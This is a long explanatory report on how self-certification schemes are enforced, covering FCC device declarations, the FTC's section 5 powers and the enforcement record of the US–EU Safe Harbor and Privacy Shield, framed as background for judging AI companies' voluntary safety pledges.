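# How self-certification schemes have been enforced, and what their record means for AI company safety pledges

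## What self-certification is and how its record can be measured

Self-certification is a company's formal declaration that it, or a product it sells, meets a standard. Regulators and customers accept the declaration first, and any outside check comes later. Much ordinary commerce relies on such declarations. Manufacturers declare that their electronics do not interfere with radio signals, exporters declare that their goods meet European safety rules, and American companies declare that they protect personal data sent from Europe.

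AI companies make similar promises. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have made a series of public pledges about their conduct that no law required at the time. Several have also published safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These promises are only a few years old, but older self-certification schemes have decades of audits, settlements and scandals behind them. That record is some guide to how such promises fare, provided one knows what its figures measure.

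### Who does the checking

Computer monitors and mobile phones both give off radio energy, so the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates both, but usually under different procedures. A monitor's maker can self-certify through a procedure called a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity. According to the FCC's *Approval Guide*, the maker has the device tested, though not necessarily in a laboratory that the FCC recognises, keeps the records, and includes a compliance statement with the product. The maker sends the FCC a sample or test data only if the agency asks, under the *Equipment Authorization Procedures* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

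The phone transmits on purpose, so it needs third-party certification, or certification by an outside body. An accredited laboratory tests it, a private certification body reviews the results, and the approval goes into an FCC database. Outside assessors are not necessarily disinterested, though. Companies generally hire and pay them, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure.

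Airliners are approved differently, through delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a company's own staff approve work on the regulator's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, appoints private people and organisations as its representatives. Hampton (2015), an assistant inspector general who audited the agency, reported that one manufacturer had approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The approval is legally the government's, although the manufacturer pays the person who gives it. Under direct government approval, by contrast, public employees do the work, as Department of Agriculture inspectors do when they examine meat and poultry.

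A company self-certifies when it alone signs the declaration of compliance and nobody reviews it first. It may hire an independent laboratory to run the tests and still self-certify. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, reserves the word "certification" for outside bodies, which makes "self-certification" nearly a contradiction in terms, but regulators and courts use it anyway.

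Governments choose self-certification and other forms of private checking largely because they lack the staff to do the checking themselves. ACUS described agencies that had more and more companies and products to oversee without matching growth in resources. The FAA gives the same reason for its delegations, and Hampton counted more than 200,000 aircraft and 1,600 approved manufacturers in US civil aviation. Another reason is expertise, because the engineers who understand a new product best tend to work for its maker. Self-certification is also faster, because a company can sell as soon as its own tests and paperwork are done, without joining a queue. World Trade Organization rules also favor it, because they forbid members to check imports more strictly than is needed for adequate confidence in them.

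Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, where sellers of non-conforming products face suitable penalties, "and/or" where someone can pull the products from the market. The last two conditions concern what happens after the sale, so a scheme that meets them on paper still depends on someone checking the products.

### False claims, lapsed certifications and substantive violations

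Published figures on self-certification schemes often combine different kinds of failure. A false membership claim is a company's statement that it belongs to a scheme it never joined or is no longer in. A lapsed certification is one that the company did not renew but continued to claim. A substantive violation is a failure to do what the standard requires.

Suppose a payroll firm joins a privacy scheme, forgets the annual renewal and leaves the badge on its website. Once its certification lapses, the badge becomes a false claim of membership, which is why statistics tend to merge lapsed certifications with false claims. The two are still worth separating, because the firm did once complete the scheme's entry process and may be protecting its data exactly as before. A rival with a current certification may be selling its customers' files, which is a substantive violation that a search for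 expired badges would not find.

These failures also differ greatly in how hard they are to prove. An investigator can establish a false membership claim by comparing a website with a list of members, while proving a substantive violation may take internal documents, interviews or laboratory work. A busy agency will therefore probably bring many false-certification actions, which are legal cases against companies that falsely claim to be certified, and few cases about conduct.

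Even the easy comparison requires a list of self-declared products. The FCC has a database of certified devices but does not require makers to register self-declared ones. In July 2026, the agency asked for comments in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) on whether to require this. It also reported that it had seen unauthorised devices on sale with the FCC logo, and that customs officers had sent it a significant number of inquiries about such equipment. Some manufacturers had put the logo on products that need no authorisation, a class that includes electric motors and mechanical light switches. FCC rules already prohibited deceptive use of the declaration procedure, but none specifically prohibited misuse of the logo, so the agency proposed one that would.

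### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Most American cases over false certification rest on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, enforces section 5. It relied on the section in the Safe Harbor privacy cases and is relying on it again in its current investigation of AI companies. Section 5 applies even when a scheme is voluntary, because a company that tells customers it has joined is making a claim that must be true.

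In a policy statement sent to Congress, the FTC (1983) defined deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency considers how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand the claim. If the seller is addressing a particular group, it considers a reasonable member of that group, so it assumes a better-informed reader for a claim aimed at doctors than for one aimed at children. The agency does not have to show that anyone was in fact deceived or that the firm intended to deceive, so it can act against a firm that forgot to renew its certification as well as one that lied from the start.

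Materiality is seldom much of an obstacle in a certification case, because the FTC presumes that express claims, such as "We are certified under this scheme", are material. It presumes the same of claims that significantly involve health or safety. Vaguer language is harder to pursue. The agency generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, as well as honest opinions whose limits consumers understand. But it refused to excuse a seller who had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the seller's other grossly exaggerated claims gave the phrase weight. An opinion also becomes actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misstates its basis. A company therefore probably risks little by saying it cares deeply about safety, but a good deal more by saying it ran a particular safety test before a product went on sale.

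The consequences of a finding of deception are milder than many people assume. The FTC (2025) describes the usual steps in an overview of its powers. It can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company may fight the complaint before an administrative judge, with appeals to the full Commission and then to a federal court. Or it may settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability, accepts an order and gives up judicial review. After a public comment period, normally thirty days, the Commission decides whether to make the order final. The finalized settlement, called a consent order, binds the company for years.

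Companies usually face no fine at this stage because Congress did not attach one to a plain breach of section 5. Advertising lawyers tell their clients in Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* that civil penalties become available when a company violates an FTC rule or an existing order. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company not yet under an order if the company knowingly engages in a practice that the Commission has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. If every company accused of a false certification settles, the agency never obtains the ruling it would need to fine the next one.

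A federal court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of a final order, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), and that maximum still applied in July 2026. Each violation is a separate offence, as *Show Me the Money*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, explains, and if a company keeps disobeying the order, the statute counts each day as a separate violation. A company that left a forbidden badge on its website for 100 days could therefore owe up to about $5.3 million, though the court decides the actual amount.

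For many years the FTC could recover money for first-time violations without a fine. Section 13(b) of the Act lets the agency go straight to court for a permanent injunction, and judges used the same power to order companies to repay customers or hand over profits. This was the FTC's main way to get money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), when it unanimously reversed an order for Scott Tucker, who ran payday lending companies, to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and forfeited profits. Justice Breyer reasoned for the Court that an injunction governs future conduct, and that Congress was unlikely to have written a separate section setting conditions for consumer redress if the FTC could get the same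 money under 13(b) without meeting them.

The FTC can still use that separate provision, section 19, but the process is slow. For deceptive conduct that breaks no specific rule, the agency must first win a final order, wait out any appeals, and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It is less clear how much the 2021 decision weakened the agency's position in certification cases, because a visitor to a website with an expired privacy badge, unlike a payday borrower, has often paid nothing that a court could refund.

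### What enforcement counts leave out

The number of enforcement cases under a scheme depends on how many companies belong to it, what share of them break its rules, what share of the violations the agency notices, and how many of those it pursues. Only the first is normally public, so a case count alone doesn't show how well companies behave. Suppose, with invented figures, that two schemes have 1,000 members each and each produces ten cases. If the regulator examined every member of the first scheme but only twenty members of the second, it found violations at 1 per cent of the companies it examined in the first and 50 per cent in the second. For FTC cases, outsiders don't know how many companies were investigated and cleared, because the agency generally keeps investigations confidential until it issues a complaint. A count of zero is especially hard to interpret, since the agency may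 have found no violations or may not have looked for any.

Random-sample audits come closest to a true rate, because every member has a known chance of selection. They require a complete list of members, so they can't be used for the self-declared electronics described above. They also tend to underestimate violations, because companies that receive notice fix problems before the audit, and an auditor who reads policies will miss conduct that nobody wrote down. Results also depend on who picks the sample. Carnahan and Phelps write that the FCC's outside certifiers may obtain devices for later checks from either the supplier or the marketplace, and a supplier has an incentive to send a good one. Small samples add uncertainty. If an audit of 50 randomly chosen companies found five violators (again an invented result), the true rate could reasonably be from about 3 to 22 per cent.

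Covert tests avoid the problem of notice. Investigators apply for a certification with a product that ought to fail, or buy goods without revealing who they are. A fake application is excellent evidence of whether a scheme would stop a dishonest applicant, but poor evidence of how many real members cheat. If a scheme approves nineteen bogus products out of twenty, concluding that 95 per cent of its real members are cheating would greatly overstate the problem.

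Targeted inspections also overstate the rate of non-compliance, because inspectors go where they expect trouble, such as to a product type with a bad history or a company with a previous offence. A failure rate of, say, 40 per cent among these suspects is a poor guide to the rate among everyone else. Targeted inspections can also miss a new form of cheating entirely, because inspectors look for the kinds they already know. Much market surveillance, meaning checks by public authorities on products already on sale, is targeted in this way.

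People complain about failures they can see. A customer notices when a toaster gives shocks but cannot tell that a company kept personal data longer than it promised. Complaint figures are therefore low for hidden failures, often close to zero, and high for famous companies with many customers and watchful competitors.

### When cheating pays

Economists who study law enforcement use a simple condition for deterrence. A company gains from cheating when the cost it saves exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty:

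cost saved > chance of detection × penalty

The figures in this example are invented. A company saves $200,000 a year by skipping the security work that its certification requires. The regulator has a 2 per cent chance of finding out in any year, and the penalty is $1 million. The expected penalty is therefore $20,000 a year, so cheating leaves the company $180,000 a year better off. Cheating would lose money if the penalty rose above $10 million or the chance of detection rose above 20 per cent.

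Under section 5, a first violation brings no fine, but the company still faces legal fees, the burden of a consent order and perhaps some lost customers. If these cost $500,000 and the chance of detection is 2 per cent, the expected cost falls to $10,000. Detection would have to exceed 40 per cent a year before honesty became cheaper. Once the company is under an order, the agency has a reason to watch it. If the chance of detection then rises to 10 per cent and the penalty is the maximum for 100 days of violation, $5,308,800, the expected cost is about $531,000, well above the saving. Section 5 can thus deter quite strongly a second offence by a company the FTC has already caught, but it does little to deter the first.

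The condition assumes that a company calculates, so it does not cover a firm that forgot a renewal date. It also leaves out customers, who sometimes deter misrepresentation as a regulator would. The FTC noted in 1983 that sellers have little incentive to misrepresent a cheap product that people buy often and can easily judge, because they want repeat business. Certification mostly concerns qualities that buyers cannot judge, so customers are a weak check where schemes rely on declarations.

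*Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) advises agencies to ask whether the law provides severe penalties and an effective deterrent before deciding how independent the checkers need to be. It treats the answer as an estimate, which is reasonable because the chance of detection is rarely known and varies with the kind of failure. A regulator with a public list of members can find nearly every false claim of membership with little effort. For conduct inside a company, the chance of detection may stay close to zero however many cases the regulator brings over false membership claims.

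## The US–EU Safe Harbor, 2000 to 2015

In 1995 the European Union adopted a Data Protection Directive that, with a few exceptions, let companies send personal data abroad only to countries with adequate privacy protection. The United States had no comprehensive privacy law, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had never found its protection adequate. An American company with staff in Germany therefore needed another legal basis to run their payroll from its head office. It could ask every employee for consent, or sign contracts using wording the Commission had approved. The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a think tank, judged these alternatives too inflexible for many companies or too hard to use on a large scale.

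American businesses pressed the US Department of Commerce for a solution, according to the World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities* (2010), a critical history by a consumer research group. Commerce and the European Commission negotiated for two years, and the Safe Harbor scheme took effect in November 2000. A US company could now receive European data if it declared that it followed seven privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the principles were binding on companies that joined.

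The notice principle required a company to tell people what data it collected and how it used them. The choice principle let people opt out of certain uses and disclosures, and the onward transfer principle limited which other organisations could receive the data. Companies also had to take reasonable precautions to protect the data (security), take reasonable steps to keep them reliable for their intended use (data integrity), and let people see what was held about them (access). The enforcement principle required an independent and affordable way to settle complaints. Outsiders could check compliance with part of the enforcement principle by reading a company's website, which made that principle convenient to study.

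### From declaration to enforcement

A company first published a privacy policy that followed the principles and stated the company's commitment to them. It chose an independent body to hear complaints, either a private service or a panel of European data protection authorities (the national privacy regulators), but had to accept the panel for complaints about employee data. It also had to verify that its practices matched its policy, though it could do this itself.

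To join Safe Harbor, a company filed a declaration with the US Department of Commerce, which checked the paperwork and added the company to a public list. The company had to file again every year. If it missed the date, Commerce was supposed to change its entry from "current" to "not current". A company that left still had to apply the principles to any data it had received as a member, for as long as it kept them.

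The Commerce Department's checks were light at first. In 2004 it spent one business day on each declaration, according to a study that the World Privacy Forum quotes. It later became stricter, turning away 33 of 513 first-time applicants in 2010 (6 per cent) and 75 of 605 in 2013 (12 per cent), according to the European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013). But it read companies' policies without fully evaluating what they did with data. By December 2011 it had removed 323 companies from the list, mostly because they had closed, merged or left at a parent company's request. The European Commission saw no sign that Commerce had removed any of them after discovering a compliance problem.

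The FTC was responsible for enforcement under section 5, except for airlines, which fell under the Department of Transportation. Banks and telephone companies could not join because the FTC had no authority over them. At the start, the FTC promised to give priority to referrals from EU member states. According to an undated slide on the website of the PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the FTC's role was to respond to complaints and referrals, not to monitor companies.

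*Privacy Enforcement and Safe Harbor* (2013), by FTC staff, reports that the agency received no referrals from Europe in the scheme's first ten years and only a few in the next three. European regulators could also suspend data transfers to a company they suspected of violations, but the European Commission knew of no case in which they had. Because violations can go undetected, the lack of referrals and suspensions is poor evidence that companies complied. The FTC eventually decided to look for Safe Harbor violations in every privacy investigation.

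### What outside reviewers found

The European Commission ordered its first study in 2001, when few companies had joined. Its author, whom a Commission official later identified as the law professor Joel Reidenberg, compared the companies' public declarations and policies with the Safe Harbor principles. He found shortcomings in "virtually every single adherent" and called the level of implementation "abysmal". Some companies had certified themselves without a privacy policy that the public could find.

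An international group of academics did a second study of the scheme in 2004, when it had 401 participants. Every policy they reviewed had a major or minor deficiency. They thought confusion about the rules was a more likely cause than bad faith. They also pointed out that clearer promises exposed a company to more legal risk.

Both studies examined documents, and the second covered only part of the membership in depth. Chris Connolly, a director of the Australian consultancy Galexia, checked every entry on the list for *The US Safe Harbor* (2008). He downloaded all 1,597 entries on 17 October 2008 and discarded those that failed a series of basic tests.

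| Test | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---:|---:|
| On the list | | 1,597 |
| Duplicates, a test entry and organisations with no EU data | 26 | 1,571 |
| Marked "not current" by Commerce | 329 | 1,242 |
| Past the renewal date but not marked | 133 | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy missing or unreachable | 57 | 1,052 |
| Policy does not mention Safe Harbor | 127 | 925 |
| Policy gives no proper information on the complaints body | 279 | 646 |
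| Complaints body too expensive for consumers | 107 | 539 |
| Claims to belong to a complaints or privacy programme that were untrue or out of date | 34 | 505 |
| Policy available only on request or with a password | 151 | 354 |
| Unauthorised seals or claims of official certification | 6 | 348 |

Only 348 of the 1,109 current members (31 per cent) passed. The tests covered just one of the seven principles, enforcement, and Connolly doubted that many of the 348 would have satisfied the other six.

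Some of his tests are open to argument. He failed every company that had chosen the American Arbitration Association, for instance, because its arbitrators charged between $120 and $1,200 an hour with a four-hour minimum. He also failed companies that supplied their policies only on request. Without these two tests, the number passing rises to at most 606, or 55 per cent. Nearly half of the members would still have failed on something that anyone could check online.

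Connolly also found 206 organisations that claimed on their websites to be members when they were not. More than half of these claims were over a year old, and the oldest dated from June 2003. Few of the lapses on the list were due to late paperwork. Allowing a six-week grace period reduced the number of non-current organisations only from 478 to 460. The figure of 206 may well be an undercount, because he started from Commerce's list, which would not include companies that had never filed.

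The list was unreliable. About one in nine of the organisations that Commerce showed as current had missed the renewal date. Commerce stated on its website that it did not guarantee the list's accuracy.

In April 2010 Germany's state data protection authorities responded by telling German companies not to rely on the list alone. An exporter had to obtain evidence that its American partner was certified and followed the principles, and to keep a record of the check. This made the scheme much less convenient. Thilo Weichert, the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, wanted to end Safe Harbor altogether.

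Connolly counted the organisations making false claims again in 2010 and September 2013. *EU/US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2013), his evidence to a European Parliament inquiry, reported 331 in 2010 and 427 in 2013. Some were household names with hundreds of millions of customers. More than 90 per cent of members now had a public privacy policy, whereas in 2008 he could find one for only about three-quarters of the entries on the list. But over 30 per cent still did not tell people where to take a complaint.

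In November 2013 the European Commission published a review that put current membership at 3,246 and cited Connolly's new count of 427 false claims. It estimated that about 10 per cent of companies claiming membership were not current members. Connolly had given Parliament a higher share, saying that one claim in seven was a lie, partly because he put the true membership at under 3,000. On the Commission's membership figure, 427 false claims would be about 12 per cent of all claims if every real member advertised its membership. Some members did not, and Commerce had admitted that up to 10 per cent of certified companies might not have posted the required statement. That figure is separate from the Commission's 10 per cent, which covers companies falsely claiming to be members.

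The same calculation gives about 16 per cent for 2008. The number of false claims doubled in five years, but their share fell somewhat because membership nearly tripled.

### The FTC's cases

The FTC brought no Safe Harbor case for more than eight years. It filed the first, *Federal Trade Commission v. Jaivin Karnani* (2009), in a California court on 20 July 2009. According to the FTC, Karnani's company, Balls of Kryptonite, sold cameras and video games to thousands of British shoppers through websites that made it look British. *When the "Safe Harbor" is Not So Safe* (2009), from the law blog Privacy and Security Matters, reported that the company had also claimed a Safe Harbor certification but had apparently never filed one. The false claim of certification was only one count in a case about cheating customers. The FTC did not allege that the company had broken the Safe Harbor privacy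 principles, according to the law firm Hunton's *FTC's First Safe Harbor Enforcement Action*.

That October the FTC (2009) settled with six more companies, all of which had let their certifications lapse. The agency brought no further false-certification actions until January 2014, two months after the European Commission's critical review. It settled 14 Safe Harbor cases in 2014 and 15 in 2015, according to *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye. In *Wave of FTC Safe Harbor Enforcement Continues with 13 Proposed Settlements*, Hadley (2015) linked the increase to European criticism and to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance.

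| Date | Companies | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | Balls of Kryptonite | Never certified |
| October 2009 | World Innovators, ExpatEdge Partners, Onyx Graphics, Directors Desk, Collectify, Progressive Gaitways | Lapsed certification |
| October 2011 | Google | Violation of the principles |
| July 2012 | Facebook | Violation of the principles |
| August 2012 | Myspace | Violation of the principles |
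| January 2014 | Twelve companies, including National Football League teams | Lapsed certification |
| By June 2014 | Two more companies | False claim of certification |
| April 2015 | TES Franchising, American International Mailing | Lapsed certification |
| August 2015 | Thirteen companies | Seven lapsed, six never certified |

The table dates the Google, Facebook and Myspace cases by their final orders and the rest by filing or announcement. Hunton reported the January 2014 round, and Gordon Rees, another law firm, noted a thirteenth settlement within weeks. The table's total matches the one the FTC's chairwoman gave the Swiss government (Ramirez 2017). She counted 39 actions, 36 over false certification and three over the principles.

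At least 27 of the 36 false-certification cases involved lapsed certifications, and at least seven involved companies that had never certified, including a bagel maker, a motor-racing school and a medical waste firm. Lapsed companies may make up most of the cases partly because they were easier to find. They were marked "not current" on Commerce's list, so an investigator only had to look for the claim on their websites. To catch a company that had never certified, someone had to come across its claim and then notice that it wasn't on the list.

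### TES Franchising, from website to final order

TES Franchising, a small Connecticut company, sold business coaching to franchisees. In March 2011 it filed its Safe Harbor declaration and named the European data protection authorities as its complaints body, which allowed Europeans to complain free of charge and without attending a hearing. But on its website, TES told customers they would have to go to arbitration in Connecticut and pay half the cost.

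TES did not renew its certification in March 2013, and Commerce changed its status to "not current". Until February 2015, TES continued to claim on its website that it had certified its compliance. It also falsely claimed there to hold a licence from TRUSTe, a private seal company.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of TES Franchising, LLC*, had one count for the lapsed certification, one for how TES described its complaints procedure and one for the TRUSTe claim. The second count came closest to a substantive violation, because the FTC considered the wording likely to discourage Europeans from complaining. The problem was also older than the lapse, as the arbitration clause had been on the website since at least March 2011. TES must have renewed in 2012 for its certification to stay current until 2013. Commerce had been reviewing policies before each renewal since 2009, so it seems to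 have missed the contradiction.

The FTC had let a similar problem pass in 2009. Directors Desk, one of the six companies in that year's settlements, had not told customers that its complaints body was the American Arbitration Association, which at the time charged $4,000 just to file a privacy complaint. The FTC acted only on the company's lapsed certification, and Connolly said the case was probably the low point of Safe Harbor oversight.

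The FTC announced its proposed settlement with TES on 7 April 2015, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth. On 20 May, after the usual comment period, it issued the complaint and final order.

The final order in *In the Matter of TES Franchising, LLC* forbids the company from misrepresenting its participation in any privacy or security programme, or the rules and costs of any complaints procedure. TES had to give copies of the order to its managers and relevant staff, keep compliance records for five years, and report to the FTC within sixty days. The order runs until May 2035. TES paid nothing, and it did not have to rejoin Safe Harbor, change its handling of personal data or hire an auditor. If it broke the order, it would face a penalty of up to $16,000 per violation at the rate then in force.

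### How often the FTC acted

Membership grew from about 400 in 2004 to 1,109 in 2008 and 3,246 in 2013. *Recent FTC Safe Harbor Enforcement Takeaways* (Retail Consumer Products Law, 2015) reports more than 4,300 members in August 2015, but this may be somewhat high because it may include lapsed companies. The Future of Privacy Forum reported over 4,000 members in November 2013, which is close to the combined total of the 3,246 current members and the 935 lapsed companies on the list that autumn.

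If membership grew steadily between these dates, companies spent a combined 22,000 years or so in the scheme. The FTC's 39 actions then amount to about one for every 570 years of membership, or an annual rate of 0.17 per cent per participant. The rate was zero until 2009, about 0.09 per cent from 2009 to 2013, and between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent in 2014 and 2015.

Most of the accused companies were not current members, though, so the false-certification cases are better compared with Connolly's counts of false claims than with membership. The FTC brought seven such cases in 2009, after Connolly had found 206 false claims, and 14 in 2014, after he had found 427. In both years, the cases covered a little over 3 per cent of the known offenders. The average for 2009 to 2014 was about 1 per cent a year, because the FTC brought no false-certification cases in the other four years.

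Enforcement cases for violations of the principles should be measured against membership, because the number of violations is unknown. There were three cases in 22,000 company-years, or about one for every 7,000.

These rates somewhat understate the agency's activity. Ramirez wrote that it conducted many more investigations than it made public and closed many of them after finding no apparent violation. Some companies may also have removed a false claim after an official telephoned them. But Connolly had given American officials his list of companies making false claims and saw little effect on overall compliance.

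### Google, Facebook and Myspace

The three cases about conduct resulted from the FTC's decision to check for Safe Harbor violations in all its privacy investigations. The agency accused Google of using Gmail users' information to launch a social network, Buzz, without giving them proper notice or choice. It accused Facebook of making public some information that it had told users they could keep private, and Myspace of giving advertisers the means to identify individual users.

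The resulting orders required much more than the one against TES. Each company had to set up a comprehensive privacy programme to identify and control foreseeable risks in new and existing products. Independent assessors had to examine the programme regularly for twenty years and report to the FTC. Myspace later left Safe Harbor, but its order continued to protect all its users, including those in Europe.

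These companies also paid nothing for their first violations. Google and Facebook paid later, to settle charges that they had violated the resulting consent orders. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, then a record, over charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated its 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. Safe Harbor had ended almost four years earlier, but the order it helped to produce was still in force because consent orders last for decades.

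Google, Facebook and Myspace were famous consumer companies whose treatment of users had already drawn public attention. The FTC brought no case under the principles against any of the thousands of lesser-known members, such as software suppliers and payroll processors, so those companies faced almost no risk of an action over their conduct.

### Whether the cases deterred anyone

When the FTC announced the twelve settlements of January 2014, it noted that a lapsed certification did not necessarily mean that a company had violated the privacy principles. Its staff had made the same distinction to the European Commission two months earlier. They added that if a company's policy promised Safe Harbor protections, the FTC could enforce that promise even though the company had failed to register.

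The Future of Privacy Forum used this point to defend the scheme. Its own research confirmed that many companies implied they were still members after their certifications had lapsed. But it argued that critics could not call the scheme ineffective unless they showed that these companies were transferring European data without adequate protection. Executives it interviewed at participating companies said that the threat of FTC action and the fear of damage to their reputations did much to keep them diligent.

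Law firms warned businesses about the risk of enforcement. After the October 2009 settlements, Privacy and Security Matters told readers to check their certifications, and in 2015 Hadley advised businesses to watch their renewal deadlines. A case against one small company could therefore come to the attention of lawyers for many others. The share of claims that were false also fell from about 16 to 12 per cent, which is consistent with the cases having helped.

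The share of lapsed members may have fallen for a less flattering reason. More companies joined in the three years before the Forum's report than in all the earlier years together, and new members had had little time to miss a renewal. Their arrival would have lowered the share even if nobody had become more careful. The executives' testimony is also weak evidence, because their companies wanted the scheme to survive. The cases plausibly made careful companies more careful, but they evidently did not deter the 427 organisations that were still making false claims four years after the first settlements.

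If a lapsed certification does not prove a privacy violation, then 36 of the FTC's 39 cases are weak evidence of how companies treated personal data, and they cannot show that the principles worked either. A lapse could also cause harm even if the American company's practices stayed the same, because a European business that relied on the expired certification might have had no legal basis for sending its customers' data to the United States.

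### The Schrems ruling

The case that ended Safe Harbor began with a complaint about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist. After Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies had wide access to data held by US internet companies, Schrems asked the Irish data protection authority, which supervised Facebook's European business, to stop the company from sending his data to the United States. The authority refused to investigate because the European Commission had accepted Safe Harbor as adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court declared Safe Harbor invalid on 6 October 2015, as Mondaq's *FTC Announces Enforcement Action, Warning Letters For Companies Falsely Claiming Privacy Shield* recounts.

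In *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*, the judges held that a country could rely on self-certification and still provide adequate protection. But they added that the reliability of such a system depends essentially on detection and supervision effective enough for authorities to identify and punish violations in practice. They did not decide whether the FTC and Commerce had met that standard, and they saw no need to examine the content of the seven principles.

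The Court struck the scheme down mainly because of government access to data. The principles bound the companies that joined but not American public authorities, and a company had to set them aside wherever they conflicted with US national security or law enforcement requirements. The European Commission had made no finding that American law limited the government's access to data or gave Europeans an effective legal remedy against it. The Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life. It also ruled that the Commission had no power to restrict how national regulators handled complaints like Schrems's.

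Better enforcement by the FTC would not have saved Safe Harbor, because even a company that renewed on time and honoured all seven principles had to hand over data when it received a valid US government order. FTC staff complained in 2013 that the scheme was being singled out, since the EU's other mechanisms for transferring data also had national security exceptions.

The Commerce Department kept accepting Safe Harbor self-certifications until October 2016, when the successor scheme, Privacy Shield, was already in place. The last valid Safe Harbor certifications expired no later than October 2017, according to the FTC (2019). In June 2019 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 companies that still claimed to be members.

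## Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework, 2016 to 2026

On 12 July 2016, nine months after the Schrems ruling, the European Commission approved Privacy Shield as a replacement for Safe Harbor. American companies still certified themselves to the Department of Commerce every year, but the negotiators added checks before and after certification.

### The 2016 repairs

Commerce had read applicants' privacy policies under Safe Harbor, but under Privacy Shield it verified more of their claims. A team of ten reviewed the applications. They asked the complaints body each company had named whether the company was registered there, and they consulted the FTC when they doubted that it had authority over an applicant. The European Commission reported in 2017 that most applications in the first year needed corrections and that many companies had described their use of personal data too vaguely.

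Under the new procedure, a company could announce that it belonged to Privacy Shield while Commerce was still reviewing its application, so an applicant that gave up halfway was left making a false membership claim. Commerce responded by setting a 45-day deadline for finishing an application. From February 2018, it also let a company publish its policy only after Commerce had approved the draft.

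A company now had to answer a complaint within 45 days, and its independent complaints body had to be free of charge, which ruled out the hourly fees Connolly had objected to. Anyone still dissatisfied could go to a new arbitration panel as a last resort.

Companies that left the scheme had to delete or return the data they had collected as members, keep it under the principles and confirm this to Commerce every year, or protect it by another approved method. Of the 38 companies that had withdrawn by August 2018, 17 chose to delete or return the data, 12 to keep applying the principles and 9 to use other protection. The companies reported these choices themselves in a questionnaire, so the duty on leavers also relied on a form of self-certification.

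Commerce also promised to review members' compliance on its own initiative and to search for false claims, and officials from both sides agreed to review the scheme together every year. By the first joint review, in September 2017, Commerce had not sent any compliance questionnaires or begun actively searching for false claims. The European Commission recommended that it do both, and by January 2018 Commerce had introduced random spot checks and a plan for finding false claims. The annual reviews may have been the most useful of the repairs because they led to action on the others.

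### What Commerce found

The later figures in this table come from the European Commission's second (2018) and third (2019) annual reviews of the functioning of the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield.

| | 2017 review | 2018 review | 2019 review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Certified companies | over 2,400 | 3,858 | just over 5,000 |
| Random spot checks | none | 100 | 30 a month from April |
| Spot checks that found possible problems | | 21% | about 28% |
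| Warning letters | not reported | over 400 | 669 for false claims, 3 after spot checks |
| Referrals to the FTC since the last review | 11 | 56 | 143 |
| FTC cases since the last review | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The referral figures are not quite consistent. In 2018 the European Commission reported more than 100 referrals since the scheme began, but the figures of 11 and 56 add up to only 67.

In a spot check, Commerce tested whether a company's contact person replied, whether its privacy policy was online and still met the requirements, and whether its complaints body was available. Commerce chose the companies at random, so the results are a fair estimate for the whole membership. About a quarter of members had a formal defect, most often an unresponsive contact or a missing policy. The rise from 21 to 28 per cent is small enough to be chance.

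Nearly all of the companies fixed the problem when asked. Commerce had to send only three warning letters after spot checks in the third year, and it referred none of these companies to the FTC. The checks were therefore good at getting problems fixed but weak as a deterrent. At thirty checks a month among 5,000 members, a company could expect one about every fourteen years, and the usual consequence of failing was a request to fix the problem.

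They also covered only formalities. The European Commission wanted Commerce to check companies' conduct as well, for instance by asking for the privacy clauses in their contracts with outside firms that handled the data. Privacy Shield expressly allowed Commerce to demand those clauses.

The search for false claims was more productive. Every quarter Commerce checked for companies that had left an application or renewal unfinished, or had missed the renewal altogether. It found 669 false claims in the eleven months to September 2019 and sent each company a letter with a 30-day deadline. Most then completed their certification, and some withdrew. Commerce referred to the FTC the 143 that did neither and kept the claim online, and in most cases the referral was enough to resolve the problem. This was an improvement on Safe Harbor, when Connolly had given officials a list of offenders and seen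 little change.

But Commerce already had files on every company in those three groups. It had no systematic way to find companies that had never applied and had simply copied the wording from someone else's website. It had tried general internet searches and found them of little use. The European Commission considered such claims potentially the most harmful, because a company that never applied has put none of the protections in place.

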